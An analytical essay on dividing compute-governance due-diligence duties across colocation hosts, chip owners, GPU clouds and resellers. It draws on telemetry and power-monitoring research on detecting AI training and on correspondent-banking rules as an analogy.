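# Dividing due-diligence duties among colocation hosts, bare-metal lessors and GPU resellers

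## What sits between a chip and the person using it

Large AI models run on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies install these by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply the electricity, cooling and network connections the chips need. The company using the chips often does not own them, and their owner often does not own the building. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, attribute this mainly to cost. Many AI developers rent because building at this scale requires a large upfront investment and has large economies of scale.

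The rented computing power may then pass through several companies between the chip's owner and its final user. This series of companies is a compute chain. The owner of the building that houses the chip deals with the chip's owner but is not part of the series. If a government wants someone to check who uses the chips and for what, it has to decide which of these companies does the checking. Heim and colleagues gave that job to "compute providers", which they treated as a single intermediary between the AI company and the regulator. They had in mind companies that both own and operate data centers, but many chains include no such company.

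### The companies in the chain

A colocation host rents out space, power, cooling and network connections for machines that others own. The industry uses the term more loosely. INCOMPAS, a US association of network and data center companies, told the US government in 2024 that customers of a colocation data center can rent equipment there as well as space. Due-diligence rules that used this broader definition would put the owner of the building and the owner of the chips in one category, so the narrower definition is safer. INCOMPAS contrasts colocation with the enterprise data center, which a company owns and uses for its own data, and with the hyperscale data center, which has at least 5,000 servers. The technology companies that run many of the largest sites, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

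A passive owner owns chips and leases them out but does not run them. It is often a financing vehicle, a company that investors set up to hold the hardware and collect the rent. Lending to a company or holding its shares does not make someone the owner of its chips. This applies to the lenders to CoreWeave, a large American seller of AI computing power that pays for most of its expansion with debt tied to particular assets and customer contracts, and to the chipmaker Nvidia, which owns close to 13% of CoreWeave's shares, according to Fortune (2026).

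A bare-metal lessor rents out whole physical servers, and the customer controls the operating system and software. A GPU cloud, or neocloud, is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips that it owns or leases. Fortune describes these companies as competitors of the cloud arms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A reseller rents computing power from one provider and sells it to someone else, and it may own no machines.

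The last party is the end customer, the person or company that decides what runs on the chips. Someone who types a question into a chatbot is not an end customer, because the chatbot's maker has already decided which model runs. Heim and colleagues similarly exclude services that offer a ready-made model from their definition of a compute provider.

| Company | What it owns | What it sells | With whom it signs |
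|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation host | The building (or a lease on it), power and cooling equipment | Space, power, cooling, connections | The company that installs the machines |
| Passive owner | The chips | The use of the chips under a lease | The operator of the chips; its own lenders and investors |
| Bare-metal lessor | Servers, or a lease on them | Whole servers | A host, if it has no building; GPU clouds, resellers or end customers |
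| GPU cloud | Chips, or a lease on them | Computing power, usually with software to manage it | Hosts and chip owners; resellers and end customers |
| Reseller | Often only its contracts | Another company's computing power | The provider it buys from; the customer it sells to |
| End customer | Its code, data and models | Often an AI product | The last seller in the chain |

One company can hold several of these roles. CoreWeave is a GPU cloud, but its managed service runs on servers without a hypervisor, the software layer that divides one machine among several customers, so part of its business is close to bare-metal leasing. Some of the hyperscalers it competes with are also its customers. A colocation host's customer doesn't have to be a cloud company either. In July 2026 the American colocation host Core Scientific announced a partnership with the chip designer AMD that rests on 15-year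 agreements for about 530 megawatts (Core Scientific, 2026). A rule that assigns duties by type of company will therefore sometimes assign the wrong ones, so duties need to depend on what the company does under the contract in question.

### One chain: Core Scientific, CoreWeave, Microsoft, OpenAI

Core Scientific runs data centers in seven US states, several of them former cryptocurrency mines, and now earns most of its revenue from colocation. Its accounts for the second quarter of 2026 illustrate what a host sells. Of $136.7 million in colocation revenue, $98.8 million was licence fees to use the facilities and $35.1 million was electricity, which Core Scientific passed on to customers at cost. The small remainder was maintenance and other items, with nothing listed for computing.

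Core Scientific's tenants include CoreWeave, which has leased about 590 megawatts of capacity, measured by the electric power a site can deliver. By the time Core Scientific published its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, it had switched on about 350 megawatts of this and expected to deliver the rest by early 2027. A planned merger between the two companies fell through in 2025. In November of that year, CoreWeave told investors that the leases would continue and that its contracts with all data center providers came to 2.9 gigawatts. Core Scientific accounts for about a fifth of that total.

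CoreWeave fills the leased space with its own systems. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025, citing the company's IPO filing, that it had 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts of active power at the end of that year. The company leases or licenses the space and does not control how the buildings operate, though it has begun to develop its own sites, starting with a joint venture in New Jersey. In some buildings, the landlord controls even the backup generators and fuel tanks.

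CoreWeave's customers mostly sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which average about five years and require them to pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not they use it. Microsoft, its largest customer in 2025, accounted for about 67% of its $5.1 billion in revenue that year.

The link from Microsoft to OpenAI is the least well documented. Heim and colleagues list the two as an example of an AI company partnering with a hyperscaler. This makes it plausible that OpenAI's work ran on capacity Microsoft rented from CoreWeave, but it does not establish how much of the work did, or when.

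The lower half of the chain is unchanged in late 2026, but OpenAI now also buys from CoreWeave directly, which changes the upper half. The two companies signed a master agreement in May 2025, and by that autumn OpenAI had committed up to $22.4 billion, according to a CoreWeave release on Business Wire. Meta has committed up to $14.2 billion. Microsoft's present share is harder to determine. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 30% of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, but the filing identifies that customer by a letter instead of a name.

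OpenAI can be CoreWeave's direct customer under one contract and, possibly, an indirect customer through Microsoft under another. If the law required CoreWeave to check only the companies it contracts with, it would check OpenAI in the first case and only Microsoft in the second, even if the chips and the work were the same. Even ordinary, legitimate business between large, well-known companies therefore raises the question of who checks whom.

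### How large the business is

Third parties now house more corporate computing than companies' own data centers do, according to a survey of more than 1,600 participants by the Uptime Institute, a data center research and advisory body (Dubie, 2026, *Most corporate IT is off premises*). Colocation, cloud and other outside providers account for 46% of IT workloads in 2026 and company-owned data centers for 44%, the first time in the survey's history that outside providers have led. Uptime expects the shares to be 48% and 42% by 2028. The figures cover every sort of workload, from payroll to AI, so they describe corporate computing in general more than the market for AI chips.

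GPU clouds have grown much faster. CoreWeave took in $229 million in all of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it took in $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier, and it forecasts $13 billion to $13.3 billion for the full year (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). At mid-year it had $104.2 billion of signed business it had not yet billed. Core Scientific, by comparison, was billing for 437 megawatts in July 2026, worth about $635 million a year.

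The two layers earn very different revenue per megawatt. Core Scientific collects about $1.5 million a year for each megawatt. CoreWeave collected about $6 million in 2025, which understates its rate because much of its capacity came online during the year. The comparison is rough, but legislators considering an expensive duty for hosts should know that hosts have far less income per megawatt to pay for it.

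Adding up companies' revenue overstates the size of the market. When CoreWeave sells to Microsoft and Microsoft sells to a developer, their combined revenue counts the same computing power twice. The number of providers also depends on whether resellers without machines are included. Few companies operate at the top of the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 60% of hyperscale capacity in the third quarter of 2023, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited by INCOMPAS, and Heim and colleagues judged that far fewer companies can support frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, than there are banks. The number of small providers has no such natural limit, since a reseller needs little more than a supply contract and a customer.

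### Due diligence and its four duties

Due diligence means checking a customer's identity, ownership and intended use of the service, and watching for changes in any of these over time. Governments have long required private companies to do this work. Heim and colleagues give the example of banks, which must keep records, verify identities and act against illicit flows of money, and of airlines, which must verify passengers and in some cases deny them boarding. Even when a travel agent sells the ticket, the passenger still has to appear at the airline's gate, whereas a seller of computing power may have no such contact with the person using it.

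For computing power the work divides into four duties:

- Identify: find out who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to run.
- Monitor: keep track of how much computing power the customer uses, and notice when its ownership or the nature of its work changes.
- Report: give an authority the facts that the law asks for, either routinely or when something specific happens.
- Stop: refuse, limit or cut off the customer's access.

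Heim and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into security, record keeping, verification and enforcement, with reporting as a separate matter. Their verification covers both identifying and monitoring, and enforcement corresponds to stopping. Record keeping supports all four duties, so it needs no separate heading. Security, by which they mean protecting a customer's models and data from thieves, is valuable but is not a check on the customer.

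Separating the duties matters because they may fall on different companies. Core Scientific could in principle cut the power to a hall of servers, but it has no contract with the developers whose work runs there. A reseller may know its customer's name but have no way to measure what the customer runs.

The duties would matter more if developers needed an AI licence, a permission from a national or international authority to train or run an AI model above a set size. Any company asked to supply computing power above the set amount would first ask for the licence and confirm that it was genuine (identify). It would then compare the customer's use with what the licence allows (monitor), tell the authority about any excess (report), and refuse or withdraw service where there was no valid licence (stop). Heim and colleagues list several of these steps among their examples, including refusal to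 deploy an unlicensed model. This would help a regulator because one provider serves many developers and can pick out the few whose use is large enough to matter. No such international licence exists. Heim and colleagues thought that oversight through compute providers would need many countries to join, since developers could otherwise move to places with looser rules, but they left the legal design to later work.

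### Four ways a gap arises

Some gaps come from a rule's wording, which may leave out a whole layer. If a law puts duties on "cloud providers", a passive owner that leases several thousand chips directly to a developer's own engineers could fall outside it, because the owner runs no cloud. If the law instead covers companies that own and operate data centers, it excludes the reseller and, read strictly, CoreWeave in most of its leased buildings.

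A rule that covers every layer can also leave a gap, because each company assumes that another has checked. Core Scientific can see that its tenant, CoreWeave, is a listed company with audited accounts, and CoreWeave can see that its customer is Microsoft. Each has good reason to be satisfied with its direct customer, but neither has checked the company that decides what runs on the chips. Every company in such a chain may still have complied with its duty as written.

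In other cases, a rule assigns a duty to a company that accepts it but lacks the information to carry it out. A colocation host knows how much electricity a data hall draws and who signed the lease. If a rule required it to report every large training run, the host would need facts that only someone further along the chain is likely to have.

The last kind of gap comes from size thresholds. To spare small users, a rule might apply only to customers that rent 1,000 chips or more. A developer could then rent 400 chips from each of three GPU clouds, 1,200 in total, without any of the three having a duty to ask questions. The developer may not be hiding anything, since using several clouds is normal. CoreWeave, for example, offers its network to large AI laboratories for connecting systems that run finished models on more than one provider. Training is harder to divide. Heim and colleagues wrote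 in 2024 that training a large system required chips in one physical location, so a size threshold may work better for training than for running models.

Closing one gap can widen another. If a legislator applies the rule to every layer, each company can assume that more of the other companies have done checks. Lowering the size limit to catch divided use brings in many small resellers, which are the least likely to have the staff or measurements to carry out the checks.

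## What each layer can see and what it can stop

Companies in a compute chain already hold much information about their customers, because they need it to send bills, keep machines running and control who enters a building. A law that requires more information would also have to require new meters, new software or new rights of inspection. The companies' control over customers is also limited. Some can switch off a single job, while others can stop one customer only by stopping many.

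### Colocation hosts

A colocation host knows its tenants well but knows little about their work. Equinix's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which covers more than 240 data centers, makes the colocation customer responsible for most of the computing equipment and software. According to its *Privacy Statement* (2025), Equinix keeps records of data center visitors' names, employers, job titles, photographs and biometrics such as hand scans, as well as customers' contact and payment details. Equinix states that it does not access or process the data on equipment its customers own or control.

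Hosts often handle the machines too. Equinix offers technicians who install and remove equipment, lay cables and deal with shipments, according to its *Cabinets, power and structured cabling*. A host can therefore usually count the racks and notice when new ones arrive. It may not learn which chips are inside, since a tenant can have its own staff install the equipment.

Equinix's *Power Draw Data* describes a system that shows the power draw of each cage, cabinet and circuit and charts it at 15-minute intervals. The system marks equipment yellow when its draw comes within 10% of the contracted cap and red when it exceeds the cap. This helps prevent overloads but is not a way to find out what the machines compute.

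The host also knows which cables it has laid. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) describes how some hosts sell dedicated links between different customers' servers in one building. Such a link can reveal that two tenants work together. A host that also sells internet access can measure traffic volume, but one that only lays the cable usually cannot.

A host can cut power, disconnect cables or cancel entry badges. Equinix's technicians already switch customers' equipment off and on at all hours at staffed sites, so switching off the power takes minutes. The contract may require notice first, and a host that cuts power wrongly may owe compensation. The bigger problem is that a power cut affects everything on the circuit. If Core Scientific switched off a hall leased to CoreWeave, every CoreWeave customer in that hall would have to stop work, and any customer in the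 middle of a training run would lose unsaved work. Cancelling badges does much less damage but leaves the machines running.

### Passive owners

A passive owner has a lease, a list of hardware and a stream of payments. It knows the operator's identity and normally the number and type of chips. It may know their location if the lease requires the operator to report it. It does not routinely see who the operator's customers are, unless the lease requires their names, or a lender asks for them, as evidence that the rent is secure.

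*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares selling a chip with renting out its computing power. The seller loses control of the chip's use after the sale, whereas the cloud provider can restrict or shut off access at any stage. A passive owner keeps legal title but has handed physical and technical control to the operator, so in practice its position is closer to the seller's. Its main remedy is to end the lease and reclaim the hardware, which would take computing power away from all of the operator's customers. If the operator resists, this could take weeks or months, long enough for a training run to finish.

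### Bare-metal lessors and cloud operators

A bare-metal lessor sees its servers mostly from outside, because the customer controls the operating system. Equinix wrote that for its bare-metal service, Metal, it supplied the physical machine and did not access any data on it. A lessor still knows how many servers each customer rents and for how long. Most data center servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that reports temperature, power and faults and can turn the server off whatever its operating system is doing. The lessor can tell roughly how hard the machines are working from these reports and the traffic counts from its network switches.

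A provider of virtual machines has more control because it runs the hypervisor on each server, so it can suspend one virtual machine without affecting the others. A provider of managed clusters (groups of servers that work on a task together) may have no hypervisor, but it often runs the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines. The scheduler's logs record which account submitted each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. These providers can usually stop a single job or account within minutes, with little harm to anyone else. But if the account belongs to a reseller, suspending it cuts off all of the reseller's customers.

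### Resellers

A reseller deals with the buyer, so it may be the only company that knows the end customer's name, payment details and stated purpose. A reseller that sells to another reseller may not know who the end customer is. Resellers usually have no access to the machines and learn about usage from their supplier's bill or dashboard. A reseller can close an account quickly if it runs the login system, but it must ask the supplier to act if it has passed the supplier's credentials to the customer.

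The table gives each company's usual position. The speeds are rough estimates of how fast a willing company could act, not counting any notice period its contract requires.

| Company | What it sees in normal business | What it normally cannot see | What it can stop, and how fast | Harm to innocent customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation host | Tenant's name and payments, visitors, deliveries, power by circuit, cables; traffic volume if it sells internet access | Tenant's customers, software, type of work | Power, connections and entry, in minutes to hours | High: everyone who uses the tenant's machines on that circuit |
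| Passive owner | Operator's name, rent, list of chips, sometimes their location | Operator's customers and nearly all use | The lease, in weeks or months if the operator resists | High: all customers on the reclaimed chips |
| Bare-metal lessor | Customer's name and payments, servers and hours rented, temperature, power, traffic volume | Programs and data; the customer's own customers | Single servers or their connections, in minutes | Low, unless the customer resells |
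| Provider of virtual machines or managed clusters | All of the above for its own servers, plus job records and often chip activity | Code and data, by design; the identity of a reseller's customers | One job, machine or account, in minutes | Lowest, unless the account belongs to a reseller |
| Reseller | Buyer's name, payments, stated purpose, billed use | Activity on the machines; later buyers if its customer resells | One account, in minutes if it controls logins, otherwise when its supplier acts | Low |

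A cloud company that sells directly to an end customer has both the customer's identity and the machine records. Resale splits them between two companies. A cloud provider that runs its own data center, one of the arrangements that *Compute at Scale* (2023) describes, has everything in the table's first and fourth rows.

### The four roles of a compute provider

The previous section compared the duties of due diligence with the four roles described by Heim and colleagues (securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer). Heim and colleagues also assessed which of these roles were technically feasible in 2024. A record keeper only stores facts about customers and their usage, which an authority could request after an incident. A verifier has to check such facts, for example by comparing a customer's declared use with the use the provider observes. An enforcer may act on its own findings or on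 a tip from the police.

Heim and colleagues judged record keeping highly feasible because providers already do it for billing and maintenance, and they rated closing a customer's account the same way. They were less confident about security. Ordinary measures, combined with good practice by the customer, would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

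Some things are much harder for a provider to verify than others. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably verify identities if they concentrated on the few customers with access to very large amounts of computing power. A provider could then afford the kind of inquiry banks make into high-risk clients, such as commissioning a report on who ultimately owns the company. They also thought providers could probably recognize large-scale training, in which a model learns from data, and large-scale inference, in which a finished model produces answers. Providers could not verify the exact code or data without looking at them directly. For the same reason, they could close an account but not reliably block one particular model.

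The remaining task is compute accounting, which means estimating how much computation a customer has used. A provider can calculate an upper limit from its bills alone:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds rented

A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The actual total will be lower because chips rarely run at their peak, and the customer may have divided it among many jobs. The limit is still useful because it rules out any larger job on those machines.

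Heim and colleagues based this assessment on published research, providers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers, which is limited evidence of what the whole industry records. Their ranking of the data by reliability will probably hold up better. Customers can falsify names, addresses and other identifying details, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing record of what hardware they rented and for how long. Measurements of chips and networks fall in between, because a customer can change how its program behaves, though this would probably reduce performance. In a resold chain, the reseller therefore holds the data that is easiest to falsify, while the operator of the machines holds the hardest.

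### Recognizing training on a single chip

The early evidence that workloads can be classified by type came from cooperative settings. MIT researchers released the Supercloud dataset, which records more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and by 2022 classifiers trained on it could distinguish AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial clouds. The MIT researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate could be too high if each error led to a report to a regulator.

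Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used more varied hardware and also tested attempts to disguise what a chip was running. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including training, inference, scientific computing, graphics and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they read nine counters that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify whether a chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time. It detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest disguised work, which was of a kind absent from its training examples.

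The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training runs. At the reported rates, the classifier would flag nearly all 10, along with about 30 other jobs. A provider could reasonably ask the customer a question because of a flag, but a flag would be a poor reason to cut off service automatically, especially since most training is legal.

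This method suits providers of virtual machines because their customers do not control the underlying system that reads the counters. A bare-metal customer controls that system and could withhold or falsify the readings. When the operator itself is under suspicion, Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their result conditional on hardware that protects the counters and the channel that carries the readings.

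With an external sensor, there is no need to trust the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI work, at 10 million readings a second. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly when the model updated its internal values, a step that draws noticeably less power than the calculations before it. Accuracy fell only slightly when they cut the data to about 39,000 readings a second. The probe requires physical access to each monitored GPU and probably continuous supervision on site. A host could arrange this more easily than a distant cloud company could,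 but currently has no reason to offer it.

A monitor can learn what a customer's permitted work looks like and flag everything else, rather than learn to recognize forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, but one alarm on one chip is too little evidence to predict the rate for a fleet, so fleet-scale tests are necessary. The monitor also needs an honest and complete initial recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits something the customer legitimately does, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, and if someone has tampered with the recording,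 it can miss training without any sign of failure.

### From one chip to a whole room

These accuracy figures don't apply to a host that meters only a whole room. The experiments measured individual chips at least once a second, while a room's meter gives one total for many chips, processors, network devices and perhaps several tenants.

The closest evidence is in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which requires less power. The site's total power consumption therefore rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham instead used a method from sonar that follows a slowly changing frequency. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96%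 of training runs by operators who were not trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

This result comes from simulated data in which one workload accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power. The inference model has not been checked against real measurements. Detection still worked when that workload's share was reduced to 20%, which is encouraging for shared rooms, but nobody has repeated the experiment with an external meter on a real cluster.

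A meter that samples every five minutes takes 288 samples a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate per sample would mean about three false alarms a day. When Kimpson and colleagues pooled the evidence over 24 hours, they got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that contained no large training run.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Equinix's charts show one point every 15 minutes, a period in which this method needs 1,800 readings. GPU clouds may have somewhat better data. Nebius, a GPU cloud, supplied rack readings at 20-second and one-minute intervals for *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of flexible power use, but these are still at least 40 times too slow. A law that relied on hosts to detect training would therefore have to require new meters, though fairly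 modest ones.

Even a suitable meter would detect only a rhythm in power use, not training itself. Some inference work, some other programs and the chips' power controls also produce regular rhythms. Equipment that smooths a site's power demand to help the grid can remove the rhythm altogether. In a room with several tenants, the host would also need a meter for each cage to know whose machines caused the rhythm.

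The slower patterns in a room's power consumption are even harder to interpret. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) models systems in which inference and queued jobs share GPUs. The queued jobs fill the gaps when demand for inference falls, so total power demand becomes steadier, although rapid changes remain. A steady power curve could therefore come from one long training run or from a busy mix of unrelated jobs.

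Power readings are also an unreliable measure of computation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that the sensors built into racks' power supplies consistently overstated consumption compared with more accurate instruments. The main problem, which better sensors would not solve, is that the energy used per operation varies with the type of calculation. Power readings alone therefore place only a weak limit on how much computation could have taken place, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concluded in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* A size rule for hosts would require converting a legal threshold into power draw, and that conversion would be subject to the same uncertainty.

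For now, a host can be confident that a tenant has a large installation and is using it heavily. With better meters, it might also be able to tell that the load resembles training, but it still could not name the developer. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may grow harder to tell apart as developers put more computation into inference and adapt finished models more extensively.

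### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption limits inspection at every layer. When a customer encrypts stored files and network traffic, a company without the key can see how much data there is and where it goes, but not what it contains. Ordinary programs must decrypt data to work on it, so whoever controls the machine may be able to read it then. Confidential computing prevents much of this access by having the processor keep the data in a protected area that even the hypervisor cannot read. The processor can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, about which software it has loaded there.

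Customers have good reasons to want encryption. A trained model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief needs only a copy of its files. Cloud companies suffer break-ins, and some compete with the AI developers that rent from them. US rules already require special precautions for health and defense data. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* points out that a malicious colocation host could install hardware inside a customer's server to read data as it moves to and from memory. A due-diligence rule that treated encryption as suspicious would therefore flag many of the most careful customers. It would also work against the first of the four roles, since a provider that can read everything its customers run is a more rewarding target for thieves.

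Confidential computing leaves much of the business record intact. The provider still knows who pays, how many chips the account uses and for how long, and an external meter still measures power use. Readings from inside the chip may not be available, because a product may restrict access to them to prevent leaks. The provider could therefore still use bills to account for compute, but might lose some ways of classifying workloads.

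The same technology could eventually let a provider verify more than it can today. In 2024, Heim and colleagues suggested that a customer might use a protected area to prove a specific fact, such as what kind of data it trained on, without revealing the data or the model, though they thought this would need further development. It would also need the customer's cooperation, and someone would have to decide which software can produce an acceptable proof. A colocation host or a passive owner could not set this up alone, because neither controls the software on the machines.

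## How banks divide the duty when one bank's account serves another's customers

When a company resells computing power, it often knows the customer's name, while its supplier holds the record of what the machines did. Banks have dealt with a similar split for decades. A bank that wants to send dollars but has no office in the United States usually opens an account at a bank that does, and it may let smaller banks send payments through the same account. The bank holding the account then moves money for people it has never dealt with. International standards and US law determine which bank must check those people, and the US Commerce Department borrowed from these rules in 2024 when it proposed customer checks for cloud companies.

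### A payment through three banks

In correspondent banking, one bank (the correspondent) provides banking services to another (the respondent), which holds a correspondent account for this purpose. If the respondent's own client banks also use the account, it is a nested account. Bankers also call this arrangement downstream banking.

Suppose a furniture maker in a small country owes $40,000 to a timber company that banks in New York. The furniture maker's local bank has no American account, but it has a dollar account at a larger regional bank, which has a correspondent account in New York. The payment takes three steps:

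1. The local bank takes the equivalent of $40,000 from the furniture maker's account and sends a payment message to the regional bank.
2. The regional bank takes $40,000 from the local bank's dollar account and sends a message to the New York bank.
3. The New York bank takes $40,000 from the regional bank's correspondent account and credits the timber company.

On the paying side, the New York bank has only one customer, the regional bank. The regional bank has checked the local bank, and the local bank has checked the furniture maker. How much the New York bank learns about the local bank and the furniture maker depends on the message in step 2. If the regional bank names every party, the New York bank can compare the names with sanctions lists. If the regional bank leaves out the local bank, the payment looks like one made for the regional bank's own customer.

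In a compute chain, the New York bank would be the company that operates the chips, the other two banks would be resellers, and the furniture maker would be the end customer.

Nesting is common and mostly legitimate. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, calls it an integral part of correspondent banking in its guidelines *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), because it gives small local banks access to the international financial system. But it also means the correspondent handles payments for banks it doesn't know. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, lists signs of nesting, including payments to or from countries where the respondent has no known business and a volume of payments far above what the respondent's own customers would produce.

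### What the international standards require

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets anti-money-laundering standards that countries write into their own laws. Its Recommendation 10 requires banks to carry out due diligence on their customers, and Recommendation 13 adds requirements for cross-border correspondent accounts. The correspondent must gather information about the respondent's business, reputation and supervision, assess its anti-money-laundering controls, and get approval from its own senior managers. It must also "clearly understand the respective responsibilities of each institution", as quoted in *FATF Recommendation 13 Correspondent Banking* from the Caribbean regional body, CFATF. Under the standard, the two banks should therefore settle who does what before the first payment.

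A direct-customer duty covers only the party with whom a company has a contract, while a look-through duty requires the company to find out who that party's customers are. Many banks feared that regulators expected a look-through duty, which the banks called "know your customer's customer". But FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) says that the correspondent (the bank providing the account) does not have to carry out due diligence on the individual customers of the respondent (the bank using it), either when it opens the account or later.

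The New York bank in the example therefore has no duty to examine the furniture maker, but it must examine the regional bank closely. FATF expects it to review the regional bank's systems for checking customers and to confirm that an auditor tests them. If a respondent is riskier, the correspondent may also have to interview its compliance staff or visit it.

The correspondent also monitors the account and can ask the respondent about any payment that looks unusual. It might ask how long the customer has banked there, who owns the customer's parent company, where the money came from or what goods it paid for. If the furniture maker's usual $40,000 became $4 million, the New York bank could ask all of these questions without taking on a duty to check the regional bank's other customers. FATF notes that the correspondent normally makes the request after the payment has gone through.

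For nested accounts, FATF also expects the correspondent to know that the nesting exists and where the nested banks do business, to understand how the respondent controls the risk, and to have some way of detecting undisclosed nesting. The Basel Committee wants correspondents to require respondents to disclose nesting when the account opens and at each periodic review, though respondents need not list the nested banks. The New York bank might learn that the regional bank serves twelve small banks in three countries without learning their names. It can also ask for the regional bank's program for checking those twelve banks.

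Correspondent banks collect much of this information by questionnaire. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, has published standard questions for respondents since the 2000s. Its current Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire dates from 2018 and has more than 100 questions. Respondents state whether they offer accounts to other banks, whether they let those banks serve further banks in turn, and how they identify such arrangements. A common form saves a respondent from answering dozens of different ones. The answers are self-reported, and both FATF and the Basel Committee accept a questionnaire only as a starting point.

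### Payable-through accounts

The correspondent has to investigate further when the respondent's customers can use the account themselves. In this arrangement, called a payable-through account, customers might write checks on the account or make deposits at the correspondent. If the regional bank gave the furniture maker a checkbook for the bank's New York account, the furniture maker could pay the timber company without sending an instruction through either bank at home.

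Under Recommendation 13, the correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has carried out due diligence on every customer with direct access to the account and can supply the information on request. FATF adds that the correspondent should have procedures to identify the account's ultimate user. This look-through duty is limited because the respondent still does the original check and keeps the file.

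The kind of access the customer has triggers the duty, regardless of the size of the payments or the number of banks in between. A furniture maker with a checkbook and one without are both customers of a customer, but only the one with the checkbook can give orders to the New York bank.

### When a US bank must ask about nesting

The main US rule, section 1010.610 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (31 CFR 1010.610), has two levels. The general level covers every correspondent account that a US bank holds for a foreign financial institution, called the respondent. The bank must assess the risk of money laundering from the respondent's business and markets, the purpose of the account, the history of the relationship, the supervision in the respondent's home country and the respondent's record. It must then check periodically whether activity in the account matches the stated purpose.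 The general level does not explicitly require the bank to ask about nested banks, which are other banks that use the account through the respondent.

That duty belongs to the enhanced level. CustomsMobile's *Special Due Diligence for Correspondent Accounts and Private Banking Accounts*, which reproduces the regulation as it stood in May 2025, gives three triggers. The enhanced level applies if the respondent operates under any of these:

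- an offshore banking licence, which forbids it to do business with the citizens, or in the currency, of the country that issued the licence;
- a licence from a country that an intergovernmental group has designated as non-cooperative on money laundering, if the United States belongs to the group and its representative agrees;
- a licence from a country that the US Treasury Secretary has designated for special measures because of money-laundering concerns.

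The US bank must then take reasonable steps to find out whether the respondent holds accounts for other foreign banks that use the US account. If the respondent does, the US bank must obtain the information it needs to assess and reduce the risk, including those banks' names where appropriate. It must also identify anyone who owns 10% or more of a respondent whose shares are not publicly traded. If the account is payable-through, the US bank must, as appropriate, find out who can direct payments and who ultimately owns the money.

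The triggers all concern the respondent's licence, such as whether it is offshore or from a designated country, so a respondent could serve fifty nested banks without triggering the enhanced level. For accounts outside that level, the FFIEC tells examiners only that nesting "may" be relevant to the risk and that a bank may choose to ask about it. US law is narrower than the Basel Committee's guidelines, which call for respondents generally to disclose nesting. Most US banks with large correspondent businesses probably ask anyway, since the standard questionnaire covers it.

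The rule applies only to accounts, meaning formal relationships to provide regular services, so an isolated transaction with a foreign bank falls outside it. For cases where the US bank cannot complete the checks, its program must set out when the bank will refuse to open the account, suspend transactions, report suspicious activity to the government or close the account.

### The ban on shell banks and the deadlines

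Under 31 CFR 1010.630, a US bank may not hold a correspondent account for a foreign shell bank, meaning a bank with no physical presence in any country. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that no respondent uses its account to serve a shell bank. The rule exempts shell banks that belong to a supervised banking group.

To have a physical presence, the foreign bank must have a fixed address, not just a mailbox, in a country where it has permission to operate. It must also employ at least one person full time, keep operating records there and be open to inspection by the authority that licensed it. A correspondent can verify these facts without studying any payments.

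The law treats the US bank as meeting the shell-bank ban and a related duty to keep records of the respondent's owners if it obtains a certification from the respondent at least once every three years. For those records, an owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of the voting shares or controls the election of most directors, so the two rules use different ownership thresholds. The respondent must also name an agent in the United States to accept legal papers.

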